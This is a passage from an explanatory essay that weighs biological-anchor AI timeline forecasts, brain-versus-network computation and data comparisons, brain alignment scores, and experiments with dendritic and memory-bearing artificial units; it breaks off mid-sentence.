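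Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique is aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make, about how developers will build transformative AI and how directly the computation estimates translate into an overall forecast. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had pointed out but still found the method useful. He wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary for general readers, that the world will probably reach some of the report's more extreme milestones this century, whatever the details.

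The evolution anchor shows how a bound can be useful. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor had about as much brain as a nematode, a tiny worm:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She thought there was about a 90% chance that this much or less would be enough with the algorithms of 2020. Her main evidence was that machine learning is already far more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar's whole training took less computation than these animals performed in one second, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the first animals with neurons.

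*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* treats the worms as proof that the method is detached from reality, because the computation in individual nematodes did not affect how humans evolved. This is a good objection to using 10⁴¹ as a best guess but a weaker one to using it as an upper bound, since counting irrelevant worms only makes the bound higher than necessary. A bigger problem for the bound is that evolution also used bodies and environments, which a computer would have to simulate or replace. Cotra acknowledged that simulating the DNA of simple ancestors might take more computation than simulating their neurons.

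Yudkowsky could accept 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper bound on the computation needed for AI without giving up his position, because AI could still arrive in 2030 using far less. He rejects the idea that the brain's computing power gives a reason to expect AI around 2050 rather than much sooner.

### Which inputs were wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) checks Cotra's inputs against later data. It relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch's figures to assess Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. Cotra did well on spending and the price of computation. She had allowed for a training run costing $1 billion by 2025, when others expected much less. In the XPT, a forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave a median of only $35 million for 2024. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their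 answers with hers.

Cotra did not account for the possibility that companies might train their models for longer, so her estimate of available computation was somewhat too low. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, the reduction in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Alexander puts her assumption at about 30% a year and the actual rate at 200%. At the higher rate, the computation needed halves in less than eight months, instead of about two years and eight months.

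Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of networks that classify images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early network called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet measure and improve performance on it directly. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

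In the medium-horizon calculation, if algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020, the requirement would fall from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10³² in 2025. Grok 4's training would then be short by a factor of about 250,000. According to Alexander, growth in computation and better algorithms now multiply to give a 10.7-fold improvement a year. At that rate the gap would close in just over five years, in 2030 instead of 2042, with no change to the estimate of the brain's computing power. Crox also got 2030 when he put the new data into Davidson's model, which had originally given 2043. *Takeoff speeds update*, another account based on Epoch's data, gives about 12-fold growth a year, compared with the 2.5-fold that Davidson's model assumed.

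Faster growth also makes the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s less important. A tenfold error in that estimate changes the compute needed for medium-horizon training about 60-fold. That shifts the forecast date by more than four years at Cotra's rate of growth, but by less than two at Alexander's.

The 2030 date is itself a forecast, however. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so Alexander compares her forecast with current expectations, which mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If those expectations are wrong, her 2050 could prove closer. The rate of algorithmic progress is also disputed. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a rate of up to 60-fold a year for matching an existing model's performance. One commenter objected that this result depends on including models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers are widely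 believed to have used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms.

Alexander finds that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the median, because the high and low anchors cancel out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging several estimates helps only if the process behind them is sound. Multiplying five guesses that are each off by a factor of two gives a typical error of about 4.6, since some are too high and others too low. But one guess that is off by a factor of a billion makes the result useless, and averaging it with equally bad guesses doesn't fix that.

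The two essays also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new methods have appeared. Alexander writes that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had happened by February 2026. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* points to test-time compute, the extra computation newer models use to work through a problem before answering. It attributes much of the recent progress to this, since GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the effect too small to matter in a forecast that spans twelve powers of ten.

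Test-time compute weakens the link between the brain and the size of a model. Cotra assumed a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second's worth of human thinking. If a model can make up for being smaller or less well trained by computing for longer, many combinations of training and running compute could do the same job, and the brain's FLOP/s doesn't determine which one to use. One commenter on the essay argued that this trade-off has limits, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

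### What existing systems rule out

If human abilities required 10²¹ FLOP/s, Dettmers's minimum figure, a lifetime of learning would take 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times Epoch's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4. Grok 4's training computation would run such a brain for less than six days, and AlphaStar's would run it for less than two minutes.

Yet AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top rank in StarCraft II, and AlphaGo Zero became stronger at Go than the program that had beaten the world's best players. More general systems have also done well. Alexander, citing the research group METR, wrote in February 2026 that AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and was progressing through those that take hours.

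AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP is a ten-millionth of 10³⁰. That difference is too large for a defender of the 10²¹ figure to gain much by objecting that a person uses only a small part of the brain to play StarCraft and doesn't spend a lifetime learning it. If half the brain were working on the game, a person would have to master it in 200 seconds to use as little computation as AlphaStar.

The computation needed to run a model supports the same conclusion. At two FLOP per parameter, a language model with a trillion parameters that writes 100 words or parts of words a second needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is roughly the capacity of two V100s and one five-millionth of 10²¹ FLOP/s. Even if the model worked through a problem a thousand times before answering, it would use far less computation than the brain would in the same time by Dettmers's estimate.

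These results show that 10²¹ FLOP/s isn't necessary for the tasks that AI already does. They don't show that the brain performs fewer operations, because it may use a less efficient method. They also don't show how much computation other tasks need, such as running a company for years or learning a new trade in a few months. A defender of the high estimate could argue that those tasks require 10²¹ FLOP/s, but would need evidence that they take so much more computation than playing Go or writing software.

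The shortcomings of GPT-4 and Grok 4 don't refute Carlsmith's much lower estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because better software might do more with the same computation.

Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 generally don't disclose how much computation they used for training, so the comparison has to use older systems. The missing figures probably wouldn't support the claim that 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary. If training computation grew 3.6-fold in the year after Grok 4, the rate that Alexander takes from Epoch, the largest models of 2026 would have used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A brain running at 10²¹ FLOP/s would perform about 500 times as much computation in a lifetime.

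## Arguing from likeness or difference to what AI can do

Some people argue about what AI can do by comparing how brains and artificial networks work, or what each learns from, rather than by estimating how many operations a brain performs. They infer from a likeness that a machine can do what a person does, or from a difference that it can't.

### A hundred steps or ten layers

People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) concluded that the brain has time for only about a hundred steps of 5 milliseconds each. The best AI programs of the time took millions of steps and handled a narrower range of cases. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had introduced this kind of argument earlier in the 1980s,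 and Feldman called it the hundred-step rule.

The rule is a good argument about brains, but it doesn't limit machines. A brain can't recognise a picture by following a long list of instructions one at a time, so many neurons must work at once. Feldman and colleagues added that one neuron can send another only a few bits in the time available, so the brain's knowledge of pictures must lie in its connections. Electronic switches are about a million times faster than neurons, so a computer can take millions of steps and still answer in time.

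Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used similar arithmetic in a 2024 talk at the NeurIPS conference. He argued that a ten-layer network should be able to do any mental task that a person completes in a tenth of a second, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). If a neuron takes ten milliseconds per step, the brain has time for ten consecutive steps in a tenth of a second. Each layer of a network performs one step for all its units at once, so ten layers perform the same number of consecutive steps.

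The argument assumes that an artificial unit does the same work as a neuron. The *Highlights* post calls the conclusion "extraordinarily dubious" for this reason, and the imitation experiments show that the assumption is false for a layer 5 pyramidal cell. But the conclusion can hold under a weaker assumption than Sutskever's. If an engineer replaces every neuron with an ELM neuron, which counts as at least 100 layers over a tenth of a second, the number of layers changes, but a network of limited depth can still do the task if the ELM neurons imitate the real ones well enough.

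A bigger gap in the argument is that it covers the number of steps but not the size of the network. A network that copied the brain's ten steps might need as many units in each layer as the brain has neurons, and as many weights as it has synapses. Even if someone could build that network, training might not find the right weights. Sutskever had separate evidence on training. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he recalled that James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch in 2010, which convinced him that deep networks were powerful. He compared ten layers to letting a brain run for some number of milliseconds in that interview too.

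Recognising an object at a glance is a fair test of his prediction. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared hundreds of networks with five people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 30% of the networks (111) scored within the human range, and four scored above it. The prediction therefore holds for this task, except that many image networks have far more than ten layers. One popular design has 152.

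Success on such tasks doesn't show that Sutskever's reasoning was right, since a network could succeed by a method the brain doesn't use. The argument also covers only what people do quickly. A task that takes an hour gives the brain time for hundreds of thousands of steps, and a network can take more steps only by running repeatedly on its own earlier results. Alexander's contrast between tasks that take people seconds and tasks that take hours is consistent with this limit, but also with many other explanations.

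### More knowledge in fewer connections

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues from a difference that favours AI. He told CBS News in 2023 that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion. Yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do", he said, and he inferred that it has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

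His premise is plausible if knowledge means facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold up to 2 × 10¹² bits, or 2,000 times Landauer's estimate of what an adult has learned.

In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Gary Marcus rejected both halves of the comparison. A brain has more than a thousand types of neuron, and it matters which types a synapse connects, while a chatbot's connections have no such distinctions. Marcus also doubted that chatbots know things as people do. A chatbot of the time could learn that Tom Cruise is Mary Pfeiffer's son and fail to infer that she is his mother. Another generated the false statement that Elon Musk had died in a car crash.

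These errors show that counting stored facts overstates what a model can do with them. But they do little to narrow a 2,000-fold gap, because a person who reasons perfectly about the facts they know still knows far fewer than the model. The variety of neurons matters even less here, since Hinton's premise is about how much the system knows, not how its connections work.

Hinton's inference is weaker than his premise, because a chatbot also reads far more than a person. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a set of notes on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gives a large model's training text as 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words). A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to finish it, and in 50 years would read one part in 3,400. So the model may know up to 2,000 times as much as a person after reading 3,400 times as much, and the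 difference in reading is enough to explain the difference in knowledge. These figures are too rough to show whether the model or the person learns better from a page of text.

A brain and a chatbot also face different learning problems. A person has many synapses and a short life, so learning quickly from each experience matters more than storing knowledge compactly. A chatbot has fewer connections and far more text to learn from, so its training has to store a lot in each one. A fair test of Hinton's claim would give a network as much experience as a person gets and compare what each had learned. The opposite test is impossible because a person can't take in 10¹³ tokens.

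In a panel transcript published by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, Hinton gave a better reason to think that machines have an advantage, which is that engineers can make many identical copies of a digital model. Pietro Perona, another panellist, added that one machine can pass on what it has learned by sending its parameters to another. Copies can therefore read different texts at the same time and pool the results, which people can't do. This advantage comes from exact copying, so it would remain even if each artificial unit were much weaker than a neuron.

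### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, compares the data that people and models learn from. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes one version. A large language model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about a megabyte a second:

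16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 6 × 10¹³ bytes.

LeCun rounds this up to 10¹⁴. He concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs differ between versions. In Le's notes, each of a million fibres in each eye carries 10 bytes a second, which gives the child 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times the model's roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives the child more data in its headline, but about the same amount as the model in the body of the article.

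The opposite comparison is just as easy to make. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay by the parent of a four-year-old, estimates how many words a child could hear by that age. At 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a child would hear about 105 million, a total the author considers far too generous. The table compares several measures of a child's data with 10¹⁴ bytes of text, allowing six bytes per word and using Zheng and Meister's figure for the eye's light-sensitive cells.

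| What the estimate counts | Bytes a second | Total by age four | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from the light-sensitive cells of one eye | 2 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 100 times as much |
| Signals in both optic nerves (Le) | 2 × 10⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 10 times as much |
| Signals in the optic nerve (Economist Writing Every Day) | 10⁶ | 6 × 10¹³ | about the same |
| Words heard, at most (*AI Learning Efficiency*) | 10 | 6 × 10⁸ | 1/160,000 |

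A child therefore has either much more data than a language model or much less, depending on what one counts. Both sides use their figure against language models. LeCun argues that text contains too little data, while *AI Learning Efficiency* argues that a general intelligence wouldn't need so much text. Both arguments could be right if seeing the world makes words much easier to learn.

But LeCun's figures don't support his conclusion by themselves. If a child and a model receive the same number of bytes, the amount can't explain why one should fall short, so his argument has to rest on what the bytes contain. He thinks text leaves out too much about how the world works. Video is more repetitive than text, which LeCun considers an advantage because a system can learn by predicting one part of a scene from the rest.

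Children born blind receive no visual data, yet they learn to talk and reason, so intelligence can't require 10¹⁴ bytes of vision. LeCun could answer that blind children learn about the physical world through touch, hearing and movement. That would make some contact with the physical world essential, but not a particular number of bytes.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the CBMM panel that five years earlier he would have expected AI to need a body or a simulated world to learn abstract concepts. The internet turned out to offer another way, because it contained more information than researchers had realised. He suspected that some knowledge of the physical world also reaches the models through people who rate their answers. He noted that the leading models were already learning from more than language, and LeCun's conclusion doesn't apply to those models.

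Needing a lot of data to learn a task is also a different weakness from being unable to do it. A student who needs a thousand examples may do as well in the exam as one who needs ten. Hinton argued at the same panel that people usually exaggerate even this weakness by comparing an MIT undergraduate, who has years of knowledge to build on, with a network that starts with none. He said the difference is much smaller when the undergraduate and a trained language model both learn a new task from a few examples.

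### Simpler units, so weaker AI

Another argument is that AI must fall short because its units are simpler than neurons. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) covered the first imitation experiment by the Hebrew University group. The headline makes the finding sound like a weakness of AI, but the article argues only that the brain may compute much more than scientists thought, and that simulating it at a biological level would take enormous resources. It gives no example of a task that AI fails because its units are simple.

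The conclusion needs a further premise, that a whole can't do what its parts can't. This premise is false. No single artificial unit can compute XOR, but three can, and networks of simple units closely imitate the layer 5 cell. Since Branch-ELM has about six times as many parameters as one artificial unit, a network of simple units might need several times as many parameters as a network of neuron-like ones. That wouldn't limit what the network can do.

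Unlike a chain, which can't hold more than its weakest link, a network can compute things that none of its units could compute alone, because the units can divide a job between them. Some designs prevent this. In a network with only one layer, for example, no unit can compute XOR, however many units the layer has. Simple units could also fail in practice, if a task required more of them than any computer could hold or if training couldn't find suitable weights. Anyone who argues that AI is weak because its units are simple has to show that one of these limits applies to a particular task.

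Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, explain how a detail can be vital to a brain without limiting what it computes. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements to the silicon in a computer chip, and the chip wouldn't work without them. These additives don't affect which programs the chip can run, but the size of its memory does. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that dendrites, ion channels and spikes are mostly like the additives. They cite models made of point neurons that explain how the brain tracks which direction an animal is facing, or how dopamine signals reward.

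They prefer not to commit to a list of unimportant details, acknowledge that some neurons compute with the timing of spikes, and call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Most of their examples come from the hippocampus and the front of the cortex. The brain's method for vision is unknown, so nobody can say which details it depends on.

AI's track record is more direct evidence of what AI can do than comparisons with the brain are. Systems built from simple units already match people at labelling photographs, surpass them at Go, and do most tasks that take people seconds.

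The systems also have weaknesses. According to the *Highlights* post, Sutskever was puzzled in November 2025 that language models did so well on tests and so badly in practical use. He said they were inadequate at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new cases. He suspected that the cause was how companies train the models or choose their data, and didn't mention the units. To show that the units cause a weakness, researchers would have to replace them, keep everything else the same, and see whether the weakness disappeared. If a later model made of the same kind of unit no longer fails at a task, the units can't have been the obstacle.

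Hinton told the CBMM panel that for 50 years he had thought making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but that he no longer really believed this. Sutskever was more hopeful and thought AI researchers might still borrow one, two or three big ideas from neuroscience. He said it is hard to know which facts about the brain are incidental.

### Measuring likeness by activity

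Researchers can also use a brain alignment score to measure how closely a network's activity resembles a brain's, even if their parts differ. The best-known version is Brain-Score, a public ranking that anyone can submit a model to. One of its tests uses neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which monkeys and people use to recognise objects.

To compute the score, researchers show a monkey a set of pictures and record how strongly each neuron responds. They run the same pictures through the network and record the activity of its units. For each neuron, they then find a weighted sum of the units in one layer that comes close to its responses. They use this sum to predict the neuron's responses to pictures that they kept out of the fit, and calculate

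score for one neuron = r ÷ c.

Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. The ceiling c is the highest correlation anyone could expect, given that a neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same input. If r is 0.4 and c is 0.8, the score is 0.5. The researchers take the median score over all neurons, repeat this for every layer, and report the best layer.

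The weighted sum makes the test lenient. Suppose one network has a unit that signals an object's height and a unit that signals its width. A second network has a unit for height plus width and a unit for height minus width. A weighted sum can turn either pair into the other, so both networks can predict the same neurons equally well, even though no unit in one behaves like a unit in the other.

About a year after the network AlexNet made deep learning popular in 2012, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects also predicted the responses of IT neurons. According to a 2025 paper by Linsley and colleagues, these networks predicted the responses better than a network trained directly on them. The Brain-Score team later found a correlation of 0.92 between networks' accuracy on ImageNet and their Brain-Score. Many researchers hoped that better AI would automatically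 provide better models of the brain.

The relationship did not last. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be worse at predicting the neurons' responses. One network with 84.9% accuracy predicted them no better than another with 74.3%. The paper also reports the same decline in three sets of recordings that Brain-Score had used.

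By 2025 the team had shown that networks got better at predicting IT neurons until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the neurons less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that labels photographs better than people do, was only as good a model of IT cortex as a small network from 2019.

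This evidence has some limits. Each monkey in the 2023 experiment saw only 14 pictures, and the team recorded from parts of the cortex that respond strongly to faces. The 2025 curve follows the best-scoring networks at each accuracy level, so it could partly reflect how many networks the team had at each level. However, the team had 111 networks with human-level accuracy, which should be enough to find a high score if high scores were common. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) found that scores for neurons level off as networks and their training data grow. So it is safer to conclude that better AI has stopped producing better models of IT cortex than that it always produces worse ones.

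### What the scores can miss

A network can predict a neuron's responses for the wrong reason. Suppose a neuron responds to cows, and every cow in the pictures stands on grass. A unit that detects grass will predict the neuron's responses well, and the prediction score won't show the mistake. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers should instead test models with experiments that change one feature at a time.

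Linsley and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in 2023. They had monkeys look at up to 256 points in each picture to map which parts made a neuron respond. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects, and things that usually appear near faces. In the most accurate network, the units that best matched the neurons responded strongly to the background.

A researcher in the audience at the CBMM panel said scores can still be useful. His field uses the models that predict the brain best to design new experiments, then adds the results to the tests that later models must pass. A model that detects grass rather than cows would eventually fail when somebody showed the monkey a cow indoors. This answers Bowers's objection only if researchers choose experiments that could expose such models.

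Sutskever told the same panel that networks and brains were turning out to represent language, as well as pictures, more similarly than one would expect. Recordings of people reading pose another problem, because brain activity changes slowly. If researchers fit a model to some moments and test it on the moments right next to them, a formula that uses only the time can predict the activity fairly well. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues raised this objection in 2024. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing on whole passages that they left out of the fit. They can then check whether a language model still predicts more of the brain activity than simple facts do, such as a word's position in its sentence.

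The same question arises for grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal reaches any of many points regularly spaced across the floor in a hexagonal pattern. Whittington and Dorrell describe networks that learned to track their position from their own movements and developed the same mechanism that neuroscientists find in flies and mammals. This might suggest that any system that can do the task will end up resembling the brain.

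Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected in 2022 that networks can learn to track position without developing grid cells, and that the cells appear only when modellers make particular choices. Whittington and Dorrell's explanation is partly consistent with this. They get hexagonal firing patterns by combining the task with two constraints: a unit's activity can't be negative, just as a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times a second, and activity is penalised. They consider these constraints legitimate because they regard them as facts about brains. But the resemblance to grid cells then comes from the constraints as well as the task, and a network's ability to track its position doesn't predict that resemblance.

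Whittington and Dorrell give a small example in which the data determine what happens inside a network. They add a third input to the XOR task that also gives the answer, but only through a difference of size Δ. When Δ is large, the network uses the third input and needs two hidden units. When Δ is small, it computes XOR from the first two inputs, with four hidden units that each respond to one combination of them. The type of unit and the answers are the same in both cases, but the internal activity differs.

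### Ability, resemblance and training

The evidence fits better with the idea that a network's ability and its resemblance to the brain both depend on what training rewards it for using than with the idea that one produces the other. If greater ability produced greater resemblance, resemblance scores would have kept rising with accuracy, but they stopped at about 70%. The most accurate networks also aren't among those that best predict the brain, as they should be if resemblance produced ability.

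Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age, but tall adults don't know more words than short ones. A network that can't yet recognise objects probably has to learn about shapes and parts to improve, and IT neurons respond to these too. After that, it can become more accurate by relying on clues that people hardly use. Linsley and colleagues found that some networks relied on backgrounds and even on watermarks printed over the photographs.

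An experiment in the 2023 paper supports this explanation. In an online game called ClickMe, people had marked the parts of about 200,000 photographs that they considered important for recognising the object. The team trained six networks to recognise objects while also relying on those parts:

total error = labelling error + λ × difference from the human maps.

The constant λ sets how much the human maps count, and the full formula also has a term that keeps the weights small. All the networks used standard designs, but those trained with the human maps predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others. Linsley and colleagues report that this kind of training doesn't reduce accuracy. So changing what the training rewarded increased the resemblance, while the units stayed as simple as before.

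The third factor seems to be which features of a picture a network learns to use, not simply the amount of data. In the 2025 paper, the less accurate networks had higher scores when they were trained on more data. But the amount of data didn't explain the differences among the more accurate networks, and neither did the number of parameters, the number of layers or the type of network. Nobody has tested the role of learned features as directly for language or reasoning.

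## Artificial networks with more complex units

Segev advises replacing every simple unit in a deep network with a unit that is itself deep. Engineers can build such networks and measure whether they do better, so the advice doesn't have to rest on a comparison with the brain.

Some supporters expect large gains. IMBB-FORTH, a research institute in Crete, complains that current AI systems are huge and use massive amounts of energy, and presents features borrowed from neurons as a way to make them smaller and smarter. *Local processors*, a review of dendrites and AI, acknowledges that language models have exceeded all expectations but suggests that designs with fewer, more local connections may help AI learn and save energy.

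### What a complex unit costs

A fair test gives both networks the same budget. Suppose a layer has N units, and each spends c parameters on its connections and e parameters on what it does internally. The layer's total is then

P = N × (c + e).

An engineer limited to 60,000 parameters can build 600 units with 100 parameters each or 60 units with 1,000 each. A limit on FLOP requires the same tradeoff. Since enough simple units can imitate any complex one, complex units are worth using only if they work better than the simple units that could be built with the same parameters or FLOP.

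A dendritic unit follows the two-layer plan of the 2003 pyramidal cell model, with its own group of inputs for each branch:

branch j: dⱼ = f(Σ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ)

cell body: y = f(Σ cⱼdⱼ + b).

Each line is the formula for an ordinary artificial unit. A dendritic unit with eight branches is therefore nine ordinary units in two layers, but each branch sends its result to only one cell body and usually receives only a few of the inputs.

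The table counts the weights for ten such units that take a picture of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels as input. It leaves out the biases, which number 90 in every row.

| Wiring | Pixels to branches | Branches to cell bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, everything connected | 784 × 80 = 62,720 | 80 × 10 = 800 | 63,520 |
| One cell body per branch, all pixels | 62,720 | 80 | 62,800 |
| One cell body per branch, 16 pixels per branch | 16 × 80 = 1,280 | 80 | 1,360 |

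The last network has about 1/47 as many weights as the first. Nearly all of the reduction comes from connecting each branch to fewer pixels, because the tree-like wiring alone removes only about 1% of the weights. An engineer can also restrict the pixels in an ordinary network, so a test of dendrites needs to include an ordinary network with equally few connections.

### Fewer parameters for small pictures

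*Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2024) tested networks with this wiring on five datasets of small images. The preprint appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. In most of the networks, each branch received 16 pixels, either scattered at random or taken from one small patch of the image. The table gives the best accuracy in the preprint for each kind of network, in per cent.

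| Pictures | Ordinary network | Dendritic, 16 pixels per branch | Dendritic, all pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 89.3 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 91.6 | 91.9 | 90.6 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 83.4 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 49.1 | 57.0 | 60.1 |

The gains in accuracy are small except on CIFAR-10, but dendritic networks with restricted inputs matched the best ordinary network with between a tenth and a thousandth as many parameters.

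The dendritic networks also coped better when every training batch contained pictures from a single class. The best one reached 59.7% on the clothing pictures, compared with 28.5% for the ordinary network. In another test, Chavlis and Poirazi added noise to the pictures, and the dendritic networks' scores fell more slowly. But those scores combined accuracy with the number of parameters and the length of training, so they do not measure resistance to noise alone.

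In their main comparison, Chavlis and Poirazi did not tune the ordinary networks separately. They trained all the networks with the same default learning rate and batch size, and for the same number of rounds on a given collection of pictures. The larger ordinary networks overfitted, fitting the training pictures too closely and doing worse on new ones. Chavlis and Poirazi tried three common remedies: other learning rates, stopping early, and switching off random units during training. Each reduced the overfitting, but not to the level of the dendritic networks. These checks are reasonable, but they are not a full search for the best ordinary network.

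The dendritic networks had their largest gain on CIFAR-10, where the network they were compared with was weakest. Convolutional networks, which process small patches of a picture, have long scored above 90% on it. The patches that helped the dendritic networks are close to an idea that AI engineers already use.

The main ordinary networks used for comparison were not as sparse as the dendritic ones, so Chavlis and Poirazi ran further tests to separate the effects of sparsity and dendritic structure. Ordinary networks improved when their inputs were also restricted. When they had the same restricted inputs and equally few but randomly placed internal connections, the dendritic networks were still more efficient, but by a smaller margin. The dendritic network that received all the pixels needed more parameters than the versions with restricted inputs and lost most of the savings.

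Sparse wiring therefore explains much of the result. Chavlis and Poirazi describe their network as one kind of sparse network and acknowledge that some others come close to it. They argue for dendrites because there are too many possible sparse designs to try them all, and biology suggests a good one. Their argument is useful for choosing how to wire a network, but it doesn't show that AI needs more complex units.

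### Equal budgets on a larger task

Poirazi also took part in a stricter comparison. In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an ordinary 18-layer network that labels photographs, on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories. They then replaced its units with dendritic ones, keeping the total number of parameters and operations the same.

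Adding branches to each unit without increasing the number of weights requires using fewer units. A layer with eight inputs and eight ordinary units has 8 × 8 = 64 weights. If each unit has four branches and every branch receives all the inputs, a layer with four inputs and four units also has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 weights. In general, giving each unit K branches means dividing the number of units by the square root of K. With 16 branches per unit, each layer has a quarter as many units, and with 64 branches it has an eighth as many.

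The two kinds of network performed about equally well, as long as the dendritic one kept at least a quarter as many units as the standard ResNet-18. The same was true of networks with 4 and 16 times the parameters, and of networks from which Wu and colleagues had removed 85% of the weights. They conclude that dendrites add little to what a network can learn for a given number of parameters, and attribute the gains in earlier studies mainly to sparse wiring.

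This seems to contradict Lauditi and colleagues, who found that nonlinear branches let a neuron learn more patterns with the same number of synapses. They also report that it classified new examples from standard image collections better. But they compared it with a single point neuron, which has no second layer. In an 18-layer network, the layer above can already combine the results of ordinary units, so dendritic units add less.

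A stronger objection comes from tests in which one network must learn several tasks. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found that a three-layer network with active dendrites did far better than an ordinary three-layer network with 500,000 more parameters. They also tried ordinary networks with 1.7 million more parameters. They argue that adding units cannot solve the problem because learning one task disturbs the weights that another task needs.

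That result is evidence that structure can matter more than size. It isn't good evidence about the effect of dendrites alone, because the dendritic network also kept most of its units inactive at any moment and the ordinary network did not. The result also depends on what the networks learned in training. An engineer could wire simple units together to copy the dendritic network, but a fully connected network may never learn that arrangement through training.

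### Units with a memory

The networks discussed so far have branches but no internal memory. The ELM neuron from the imitation experiments adds a fading memory. In 2023 Spieler and colleagues tested it on the Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks in which a network has to connect pieces of information far apart in a long sequence.

In the hardest task, Pathfinder-X, a network receives a 128 × 128 pixel image one pixel at a time. After about 16,000 steps, it must determine whether a path joins two dots. The ELM neuron scored 77.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A standard Transformer, the design behind most language models, failed to learn the task.

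Other designs did better. S4, a state-space model that updates its memory with linear equations, scored 88.1%. Mega, which combines moving averages with the attention mechanism of a Transformer, scored 98.0%. S4 also beat the ELM neuron on four of the five other tasks, including recognising objects in pictures, where S4 scored 87% and the ELM neuron 50%. The ELM neuron did better on the fifth, classifying text, where it scored 80% and S4 scored 76%.

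The ELM neuron had between 100,000 and 200,000 parameters, while S4 and Mega had about 600,000 each, so the comparison doesn't show which design uses its parameters best. Since S4 and Mega succeeded without neuron-like units, a Transformer's failure on a long sequence doesn't prove that AI needs such units.

The winning version is also only loosely a "neuron", because it used 150 memory values, about ten times as many as the model needed to imitate the pyramidal cell. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions from it about what living neurons can learn, and suggest connecting smaller ELM neurons into networks instead.

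Dendritic spiking networks also combine branches with fading memory, but their units send spikes instead of graded numbers. The obstacle had been speed. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible and Scalable Deep Dendritic Spiking Neural Networks with Multiple Nonlinear Branching*, mention an earlier design that nobody had used in networks of more than five layers. They made each branch's voltage follow a simple linear rule:

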